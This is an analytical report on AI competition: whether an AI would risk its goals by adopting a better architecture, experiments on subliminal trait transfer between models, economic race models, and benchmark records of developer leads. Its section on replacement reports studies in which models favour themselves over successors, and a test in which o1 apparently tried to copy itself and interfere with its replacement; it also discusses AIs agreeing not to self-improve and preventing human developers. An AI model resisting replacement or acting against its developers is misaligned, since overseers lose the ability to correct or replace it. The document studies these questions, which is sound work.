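The AI may also be able to wait. Suppose q is now 0.5, a year of alignment research would raise it to 0.8, and there is a 10% chance that a rival permanently overtakes the AI during that year. Waiting and then switching gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68, compared with 0.6 for never switching and 0.475 for switching immediately. If the chance of being overtaken were 40%, waiting would give only 0.46, slightly worse than switching immediately. So a pause like the one Salib predicts makes sense for an AI with a comfortable lead, but much less sense in a close race.

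Repeated switches make the problem worse. If an AI accepts a 63% chance that its goals will carry over at each of five switches, its original goals have only about a 10% chance of surviving all five. Even at 95% per switch, they have about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

### Ways around the problem

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. An AI might also be better than people at aligning its successors, since it could test thousands of variants and compare their choices with its own in millions of situations. Salib thinks aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as for people, but an AI with a simple goal might find it easier because it has less to pass on.

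Changing the architecture may also have little effect on an AI's goals. Pope, in *Research agenda*, tentatively argues that current models get most of their behaviour from their training data and that most improvements to training algorithms so far have had little effect on values. On this view, an incumbent could train the new network on the data it was itself trained on and expect similar goals. That is plausible if the new network learns from text much as transformers do, but less so if it uses the kind of brain-like method Byrnes expects, which would learn mainly from its own experience.

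The incumbent could also use the new design as a tool. The new network would propose chip designs, proofs or experiments, and the incumbent would check the results and make the important decisions. Stockfish's developers did something similar when they added a neural network to its existing search. Salib's argument does not cover tools that have no model of their own goals. But if the new design is mainly better at planning and judgement, the incumbent would have to let it make decisions to get most of the benefit.

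Small steps are safer if the AI can check each one. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of altering the AI's goals, and a test catches 80% of these failures, so that the AI can discard the faulty version and try again. About 1% of the versions it accepts will then have altered goals, and the original goals have about a 90% chance of surviving ten steps, compared with 60% without the test. The AI has to run the test before the new version takes over because, as Salib notes, a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals. Small steps are harder to find between two very different architectures than between two versions of one.

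An incumbent can avoid risking its goals for a while by making only improvements that don't change its weights. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement. Exact copies also have the same goals, although an AI whose goal is to bend metal *itself* would be creating competitors by making them. Neither method raises the limit on how capable an old design can become, so a newcomer with a higher limit could still overtake it.

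Finally, an AI may not be strongly attached to its present goals. If it aims only to do its current task well, it has no reason to care what a later model does.

### Whether traits pass between models

Experiments on *subliminal learning* test part of this directly. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. This "student" also came to prefer owls. The preference largely failed to transfer when the student had a different base model (the version that later training starts from), for example when a Qwen model learned from GPT-4.1.

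Cloud and colleagues argue that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's output also moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student picks up teacher traits unrelated to that output. This doesn't happen when the student starts from different weights.

Later tests have mostly found weak or no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

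In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and measured how much the student's probability of naming that animal rose. The first four rows cover small models in the Pythia family, and the last covers transfer between Pythia and OLMo.

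| How the student differed from the teacher | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A little therefore gets through even to a new architecture, but far too little for an incumbent to rely on.

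A successor built from the incumbent's own base model can inherit much more. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers from a teacher that they had steered into cheating at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% before training. An incumbent could pass on its flaws this way as well as its goals. But the effect is unreliable even within one family. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on details of the training and often disappeared when they changed the instructions at the start of a conversation. It also vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set, though Tang and colleagues got transfer with full training in a small model.

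All these experiments measure traits that pass between models through unrelated data. An incumbent that wanted to pass on its goals would train its successor directly on many examples of the choices it favours. Tang and colleagues cite work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. So an AI's goals probably won't carry over to a new architecture automatically, but the AI may be able to train them into it. A researcher can detect a fondness for cats by asking the model, but checking a goal is harder because it has to hold up in situations that nobody has tested.

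### How models respond to being replaced

Current models vary widely in how they treat their replacements. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the same test scores for an old and a new system and asked whether to upgrade. Each model answered once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. Thirteen models reversed their recommendation in their own favour in more than 40% of cases. They pointed to the costs of switching when they played the old system and dismissed those costs when they played the new one.

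The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, and a design good enough to overtake an incumbent should have a larger advantage. The bias also weakened when the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old model. For one Qwen model that reasons before answering, the rate fell from 33% to 17%. In a test with real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89% of the time but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. Some of this may be role-play, since a model told that it is the deployed system may argue for the side it has been given.

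Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in only 3.5% of cases. But it also agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores, so it may have been deferring instead of weighing the evidence. Some models have done more than give biased advice. In a 2024 test described in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o1 found messages about its upcoming replacement, and in about 2% of runs it tried to copy itself and interfere with the new model.

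What a model protects seems to depend on what it identifies with. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained versions of five open models to identify with their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text defined "I" and contained no wishes or intentions. Even so, versions that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than models without this training to refuse to let an operator replace those weights. An incumbent AI that identified with its weights would have a reason to reject every new architecture, even one that kept its goals perfectly.

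In another scenario, each model had built a more capable successor and had to choose how to set it up. The untrained models chose a successor that followed the human operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves 43–48% of the time. These versions accepted being replaced as long as something of theirs survived. However, the answers were multiple-choice responses to imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho had deliberately trained these versions to have such attachments. The untrained models' answers suggest that an AI's reluctance to be replaced by a successor unlike itself is weak by default, but a fairly small amount of training can strengthen it.

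### A newcomer with less to protect

A newcomer can avoid this delay and adopt each better design as soon as it works if its developers care only about performance, or if its AI is indifferent to its successor's goals. Suppose the incumbent is four times as capable as the newcomer and doubles its capability every year, while the newcomer has a new design that lets it double every six months. The newcomer would catch up after two years. If the incumbent needs one year to make sure its goals will carry over, it can adopt the same design while it is still twice as capable as the newcomer. If it needs three years, the newcomer will be twice as capable by the time the incumbent switches.

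Competition therefore favours AIs that worry less about keeping their goals, even if most AIs would prefer to wait. Salib thinks AIs might escape this race by agreeing not to improve themselves. At first, only a few AIs may be capable of self-improvement, and they might be able to read one another's code to confirm their intentions. But human developers could still build a better system, so the agreement would hold only if the developers stopped too or the AIs found a way to prevent them.

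The newcomer's advantage in speed comes with a risk if its AI does have goals. If the AI hands control to each new design without checking that the design shares those goals, its successors may overtake the incumbent and then use their lead for something that neither original AI wanted.

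## Models of a leader and a follower

The growth equations so far assume that the incumbent and the newcomer improve separately. In practice, each developer watches the other, copies what it can and decides whether competing is still worth the money. Several models include both compounding and catching up. They reach very different conclusions, each of which depends mostly on one or two assumptions.

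### Patent races

Economists first studied this problem in races to patent an invention. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a small head start is enough to make the follower give up.

In their simplest model, two firms pay the same amount each month for research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if two firms kept going until one succeeded, both would expect a loss. Under these conditions, the firm that started second quits immediately, even if it started only a day later and has almost as good a chance of winning. If both carried on, the earlier starter would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile against a competitor. It would then never leave, so the second firm would have to. Because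 the second firm can foresee this, it has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

This result depends on the follower being unable to gain experience faster than the leader. Such a follower could still win by luck but could never become the favourite, and Fudenberg and colleagues found that followers stay in the race only if they have some chance of becoming the favourite.

Research with two stages can give them that hope. Suppose each firm must make a preliminary discovery and then turn it into a product whose patent is worth $100 million. The second stage costs $20 million a year and takes a firm working alone two years on average, so reaching it alone is worth $60 million. If both firms reach it, one will finish after a year on average. Each can then expect half the patent's value minus a year's costs, or $30 million. The first stage costs $10 million a year. The leader makes the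 preliminary discovery at an average rate of 0.3 a year, and the less experienced follower at 0.2.

Until one of them makes the discovery, a year of research costs the follower $10 million and brings an expected gain of $12 million (0.2 × $60 million), so it stays in the race. It has a 40% chance of making the discovery first. If it does, the discovery is worth only $30 million to the old leader, whose expected gain falls to $9 million a year, so the old leader quits. The follower has leapfrogged the leader through luck at a stage that decided the rest of the race, without a better method or a bigger budget.

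Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. In a third model, progress comes in steps, and each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Suppose that in any month a firm can take one step for $10 million or two for $30 million, and that the first to finish wins $100 million. If both finish in the same month, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

If the firms are level with one step to go, both pay for the faster pace and each expects to earn $20 million, although a firm with no rival would go slowly and earn $90 million. If the leader has one step left and the follower two, both firms choose their moves at random, because the follower would chase if it knew the leader was going slowly and quit if it knew the leader was hurrying. In equilibrium the leader hurries 40% of the time and the follower chases 40% of the time, so the follower draws level in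 24% of such races and wins 12% of them. A follower two or more steps behind always quits.

The shorter the delay before firms see each other's progress, the smaller the lead at which followers give up. With no delay, any lead would be enough to make them give up. A leading AI developer that hides its progress makes copying harder, but by the same reasoning a follower that hides its own progress may catch up before the leader reacts.

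AI developers would probably quit less readily than these models predict. The patent race ends with one discovery and the loser earns nothing, but a company with the second-best AI model can still sell it. A government may also fund a national developer that would never make a profit.

### When leads spread through an economy

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models a competition between two groups of countries after AGI arrives, in which neither side quits. The title phrase is an economic counterpart to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and means a lead that compounds until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter.

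Sytsma tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality. Once any initial advantage has faded, and if both sides have enough hardware, the first two gaps follow

dx/dt = mx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + nz

where x is the technology gap and z the deployment gap. Wider use of AI improves the technology through data and experience (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). The number n is negative, because a deployment lead shrinks as markets fill up and others copy. The number m is negative if diffusion wears a technology lead away, and positive if better AI widens the lead faster than diffusion can shrink it. For two close rivals that follow the power law dA/dt = kA^p, m is (p − 1) times their growth rate, less the effect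 of diffusion.

Leads fade if m + n is negative and mn is greater than βρ, and grow if either condition fails. Suppose m and n are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other did not affect it. With β and ρ at 0.1, mn is 0.04 and βρ is 0.01, so leads fade. With β and ρ at 0.3, βρ rises to 0.09, so leads grow. A leader that starts twice as good in both technology and deployment is then four times as good after seven years and sixteen times as good after fourteen, even though its technology leaks quickly. Sytsma calls this loop between technology and deployment a flywheel.

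A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it can also keep the follower behind if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. Suppose m is −0.1, β is 0.5, and a hardware gap shrinks by about 15% a year if nobody invests. Under Sytsma's condition for this case, leads grow if the leader invests more than about 2.5% of its output a year in AI infrastructure. Sytsma puts world spending on cloud computing at a few tenths of a percent of output, and considers investment rates up to a wartime level of 10%.

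Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. The 4,000 runs covered initial advantages lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with investment responding either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The runs divide as follows:

| Outcome after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead grows, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
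| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs reached the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. But the share in which the lead faded stayed close to 20%, because the stability condition, which determines whether a lead grows, doesn't depend on the length of the head start. The length affects only how large a growing lead becomes.

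The percentages are not probabilities, because the range Sytsma chose for m determined the outcome of most runs. Sytsma drew m evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and the lead always grows when m is positive. The upper limit comes from Forethought's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress. Sytsma assumed a fourfold speed-up, counted half of it as relevant to technology in general, and assumed that a quarter of the benefit would stay with the leader after diffusion. No data support the last figure. The calculation also produces a difference in growth rates, which would normally widen a logarithmic gap by the same amount each year. Sytsma instead used it as a value of m, which makes the gap itself compound and is a much stronger assumption.

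Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance. The claim that it is sufficient is close to true by definition, since Sytsma counts a run as an intelligence explosion if m is positive, meaning the technology lead grows by itself despite diffusion. If AI improved explosively but rivals quickly copied every advance, m would be negative and the run would not count as one.

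The finding that dominance in the model does not require an intelligence explosion is more informative, though it rests on few runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 82 had a negative m. In 80 of these, the leader turned its income into hardware faster than the follower could, and in the other two the flywheel was enough. These gaps also took longer to grow that large than those in runs with a positive m, which took about ten years on average. Only about one in eighteen of all the runs with a negative m produced a hundredfold gap.

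Sytsma then tested what a follower could do by the time the leader's income was five times its own. *Denial* means cutting the leader off from chips and supply chains to slow its research and hardware construction. *Containment* means keeping the leader's AI products out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented.

| Policy | If m is positive | If m is negative |
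|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on hardware and income, because it weakens several links in the loop at once. It does little against a self-reinforcing technology lead. Starting earlier helps, but even strong early denial prevents only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. Sytsma does not model what denial would cost, or how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose it.

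The follower's prospects also depend on the form of diffusion. Sytsma keeps m constant regardless of the gap's size, but notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, a lead that grows forever in the model could instead settle at some very large size.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Diffusion has a larger part in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which asks how long a country could pause its AI development before a rival overtook it. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human experts in every field. The follower improves at the speed

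own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

and the second term is zero if the follower is ahead. Its own research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. The constant δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

A simplified version with constant speeds shows why catching up can take longer than the calendar lag. Suppose the leader gains one point a month and is six points ahead. The follower keeps pace, with 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower at first continues at one point a month. But as the gap closes, it has less left to learn. After six months it is still 1.9 points behind and gains only 0.45 a month, and it needs about 12 months to draw level. In general, the catch-up time is

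ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

where G is the gap when the leader stops and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

Gan's main scenario takes a lag of about six months and a catch-up time of about 12 months as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculated that diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress to make the two consistent. With the simpler formula and the same 12 months, a lag of four months would imply 94% and a lag of eight months 58%. Nobody has measured this share. Gan describes all these numbers as illustrations, not estimates of any country's capabilities.

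A follower that relies less on diffusion catches up sooner from the same lag. In the table, the follower always starts six months behind. The last column uses Gan's formula to show the share of compute the leader must keep spending on research to avoid ever being overtaken. At full speed, the leader spends 50%.

| Follower's research speed, compared with the leader's at the same capability | Progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Research share the leader needs |
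|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 0.9% |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 4% |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 9% |
| 71% | none | 6.0 months | 25% |
| 100% (equal compute) | none | 4.4 months | 50% |

Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every year, so a follower with the same compute as the leader has about 40% more capacity than the leader had at the same stage. It needs only 4.4 months to make progress that took the leader six. The follower also doesn't slow down as it catches up, because it doesn't depend on the leader's ideas. A public estimate that one country is six months behind another is therefore of little use in judging how long the leader can safely stop, unless the leader also knows where the follower's progress comes from.

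A leader that slows down but doesn't stop stays ahead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. Diffusion doesn't count towards this threshold, because it shrinks to zero as the gap closes. In the simplified example, a leader that slows from one point a month to 0.5 is never overtaken. But its lead shrinks towards 2.25 points, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about seven. If it slows to 0.1 points a month, the follower passes it after 16 or 17 months.

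The 0.9% figure in the table is low because of two assumptions that reinforce each other. The follower's own research is assumed to be weak, and quadrupling research compute is assumed only to double research speed. At those values, the follower achieves by itself what the leader could achieve with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Weak research also limits the follower once it gets ahead. In one simulation, both countries agree to pause for three years, but the follower secretly continues. It passes the leader, then slows down because it has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first.

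If both sides pause, the capability gap stays the same but the catch-up time shrinks. Both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that broke the agreement later would have more compute for catching up. In Gan's main scenario, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, so the leader must detect cheating sooner as the pause goes on. Using invented values for what each side gains from cooperating and pays for inspections, Gan finds that an agreement could last about 19 months before sufficient inspections cost more than the agreement was worth.

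Before any agreement, the leader could lengthen its lead by protecting its secrets or restricting the follower's chip supply. Halving diffusion adds about three months to the 12-month catch-up time, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds about a month and a half.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that faster progress would make an ordinary lead decisive. Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the speed Christiano expected, a lead of between about four months and three years should be worth as much as 30 years did then.

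Leads of that length seemed common among technology companies, and Kokotajlo thought that an AI developer could keep one. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but technology leaks more from a whole economy than from one company. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

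Within a few months, Kokotajlo found a mistake that none of the post's critics had noticed, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The argument had treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. Suppose public research produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has. A rival that relies on public research needs three years to match it. If public research speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

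If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in time would stay constant, as it does for any two systems that follow the same growth law. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal.

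The correction greatly weakens the original argument. When progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead needed for dominance falls from 30 years to three. But unless the leader's own discoveries speed up by more than everyone else's, its actual lead also falls by a factor of ten, from three years to about four months. The leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs, so acceleration alone has not brought it closer to dominance.

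Kokotajlo still believed that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of a few months to three years are common. Kokotajlo's estimate of how hard it is to keep such a lead had changed. A reader suggested that spying and leaks depend on people and would not speed up as much as research, so the leader could accumulate more secrets before rivals learned them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help but was unsure it would be enough.

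According to the corrected argument, a leader's prospects depend mainly on how much of its progress it produces itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The 30% figure is his judgement and does not come from the model. But outsiders could try to estimate a company's share of this research, which should rise if the company automates its research and stops publishing.

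### Building on the leader's own model

All of these models leave out a shortcut that followers can take when the leader sells an AI that can do research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on each of three generations of AI, each of which helps to build the next, and then sells access to the third. A follower that uses the third generation for its own research may be able to build the fourth without having paid for the first two. If both companies started with $40 billion, the leader has $10 billion left for the fourth generation and the follower has all $40 billion. Under Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, the follower now works twice as fast as the leader.

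Unlike ordinary diffusion, this lets the follower use the leader's best research tool, so the follower could pass the leader. In Gan's equation, the follower's research would depend on the leader's capability as well as its own.

The example understates the leader's advantage in several ways. The leader earns money from its customers, has been using the third generation for longer, and knows how it made the earlier ones. A follower that can ask a model questions still has to work out how to train one as good. The leader could also sell only weaker or more specialised models, or limit how much any customer can use them. Usage limits could matter a great deal, because automated research may need many copies of a model running at once. These restrictions would not stop a follower that stole the model's weights and had the chips to run it.

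None of the models above lets the leader choose how much of its own capability to rent out.

### Where a new method would enter

The models differ in what they include, but most omit the possibility of a newcomer with a fundamentally better method.

| Model | What it includes | What it leaves out | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Decisions to quit or speed up, luck, delayed news of a rival's progress | Copying, AI that speeds up research, better methods | Followers quit unless they have a chance of becoming the favourite |
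| Sytsma | Technology, deployment, hardware, income, diffusion | Better methods, more than two sides, changes in the strength of feedback | Leads grow if feedback outweighs diffusion, and fade if it does not |
| Gan | The follower's own research, diffusion, growing compute | Better methods, learning by a leader that has fallen behind | A follower passes the leader only if its own research is faster |
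| Kokotajlo, as corrected | Public and secret ideas | Compute, ideas getting harder to find, better methods | Leads in time shrink as public research speeds up |

The two-stage patent race comes closest to modeling leapfrogging, since a lucky discovery can put the follower ahead. But both firms are looking for the same discovery, so the follower cannot win by trying something the leader has ignored.

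A sudden change in the technology gap can represent a new method in Sytsma's equations. In the earlier case, m and n are −0.2, β and ρ are 0.3, and the leader is twice as good in both technology and deployment. A method that makes the newcomer's AI twice as good only removes the technology gap, and the leader's wider deployment then rebuilds its lead. To reverse the contest, the newcomer needs a more than fourfold improvement, or more than sixteenfold after seven years of growing leads. Past that threshold, the feedback that had protected the leader works for the newcomer, whose own lead starts to grow. Compounding leads therefore do not necessarily keep the leader safe, because a large enough improvement by a follower can still reverse the contest.

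In Gan's model, a new method would speed up the follower's own research. The follower in the main scenario works at 13% of the leader's speed. To overtake a leader that never slows down, it would need a method more than 7.6 times as productive as its current one, and enough time to use it before the leader reached the top of the scale. A follower that already works at 71% of the leader's speed would need a method only 1.4 times as productive. Both figures hold only if the leader doesn't adopt the method too.

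## How long leads have lasted among AI developers

If leads in AI already compound, the gap between the best developer and the next best should have widened in recent years. The broadest public record of this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021 but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the usable record starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

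The table divides this record into periods in which one developer had the highest-scoring released model. A lead is the difference in points between that model and the best model from any other developer. Most of the scores come from data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. The last two rows use later scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

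| Developer | Model that took the lead | Date | Time in front | Lead at first | Widest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 days | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 days | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 days | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 days | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 194 days | 6.6 | 7.5 |
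| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 days | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 days | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 days | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 3 to 4 months | 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | about September 2026 | 1 to 2 months | about 2 | about 2 |
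| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | at least 8 days | 5 | 5 |

The smallest leads are unreliable because Epoch's 90% range for a leading model usually extends two or three points either way, and scores shift whenever Epoch updates the index. In another version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.3 points above Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic may not have taken the lead in June 2026.

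Individual models lose first place quickly. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, and their median time on top was about seven weeks. In the September data, eight of the 17 changes at the top were OpenAI replacing its own model. OpenAI had the top-scoring model on 86% of the days between GPT-4's release and June 2026. A developer that releases models more often shortens each model's time in front without losing its own lead, though The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents the fast turnover partly as a sign of much fiercer competition.

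### Whether the gap has widened

Each tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points, so equal differences in points correspond to roughly equal capability ratios. If leads were compounding, the difference in points would grow, but it has not grown steadily. On 1 July 2023 the leading developer was 11.5 points ahead of the next. At six-month intervals after that, up to 1 July 2026, the lead was 5.1, 1.2, 7.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 0.8 points. It was back to 5 points in November 2026.

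This test would detect only strong compounding. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the top score rose by 36 points, which corresponds to about 260 times as much effective compute. Suppose two developers had followed the same growth law over that period without learning from each other, and one had started two points ahead. Its lead would have grown to about 17 points with a feedback exponent of 1.5, which would be obvious, but to only 2.6 points with an exponent of 1.05, which nobody could distinguish from noise.

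The time lag has also stayed fairly steady. Epoch's data show how many days passed between the release of each record-setting model, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and the release of a higher-scoring one by another developer. Rivals took 352 days to beat GPT-4's score. The median was 78 days for records set in 2024, 103 days for those set in 2025 and 96 days for those set between January and April 2026, so the closest rival has usually been about three months behind. Small differences in score can distort individual cases. No rival beat o3's score for 216 days, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84.

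A steady lag in calendar time is compatible with compounding, but the same lag means a larger gap in scores when progress is faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Three months of progress was about 1.5 points at the old pace and is 3.5 at the new one. This alone should have roughly doubled leads measured in points, but leads are too erratic to show whether it did.

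### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Such estimates depend on how one measures the lag, because models come out in steps and rarely have exactly the same score. According to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can compare the follower with the leader's model just above it in score, compare it with the one just below, or fit a smooth line to each side's scores. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, R1 scored lower than OpenAI's one-month-old o1 but higher than its four-month-old o1-mini, so the lag was one month by the first method and four months by the second.

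The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed in the first half of 2026. At the end of March, the best Chinese model was 9 points behind the American leader and had only just passed a model from almost ten months earlier. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 5 points behind, and the most recent leading model it had passed was about five months old. The top American score has since risen by around 11 points, so the gap will have grown again unless Chinese developers have gained as much.

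A small percentage lead can represent a long time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report called the gap "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026 (as reported by Business Today, 2026). But on Epoch's index, the American lead at the end of that month was about 6% of the top score, equivalent to eight to ten months of progress.

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would normally fall further behind if it had to make every discovery itself. China's fairly stable lag suggests that much of its progress comes from the diffusion of others' discoveries, although Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad and may use their own more efficiently.

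*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are also behind the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, up slightly from three months in their October 2025 estimate. Four months may be too low, because the average gap was 8 points on the index, which would take nearly seven months to close at the recent pace. In June 2026 the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, still scored below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier.

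### GPT-4's year in front

GPT-4 led for more than three times as long as any model since. Its initial lead of 16.5 points is probably an overestimate, because few rival models from spring 2023 have scores. Anthropic had cut the gap to about 5 points by August 2023, and Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 in February 2024.

During that year, OpenAI released two updated versions of GPT-4, and neither scored higher than the original. Because the leader's public score did not rise, the 352 days are close to a direct measurement of how long it took to catch up.

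OpenAI's lead did not compound in this period, but its models could do little to help develop better ones. Although GPT-4 could write short programs, it could not carry out a research project.

### o1 and the spread of reasoning models

OpenAI opened its next large gap with a new method. A *reasoning model* writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers use reinforcement learning to make those steps more useful. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The full version of o1 followed in December and was 7.5 points ahead of the best rival. Other developers soon had reasoning models of their own:

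| Model | Released | Days after o1-mini | Score compared with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 3.0 lower |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 6.5 lower |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 0.9 lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 2.0 higher |

DeepSeek passed o1-mini in a little over four months, and Google passed the full o1 about two months later. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 three weeks after that. AI companies adopted o1's main idea much faster than Stockfish's developers adopted AlphaZero's, which took them nearly three years.

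The inventor in this case was also the incumbent, so the episode does not show what happens when a newcomer finds the better method. But a newcomer with the same advantage would have had only four to six months to turn it into something more lasting, such as customers, money or chips, before larger companies had the method too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In a June review, Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but said it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them.

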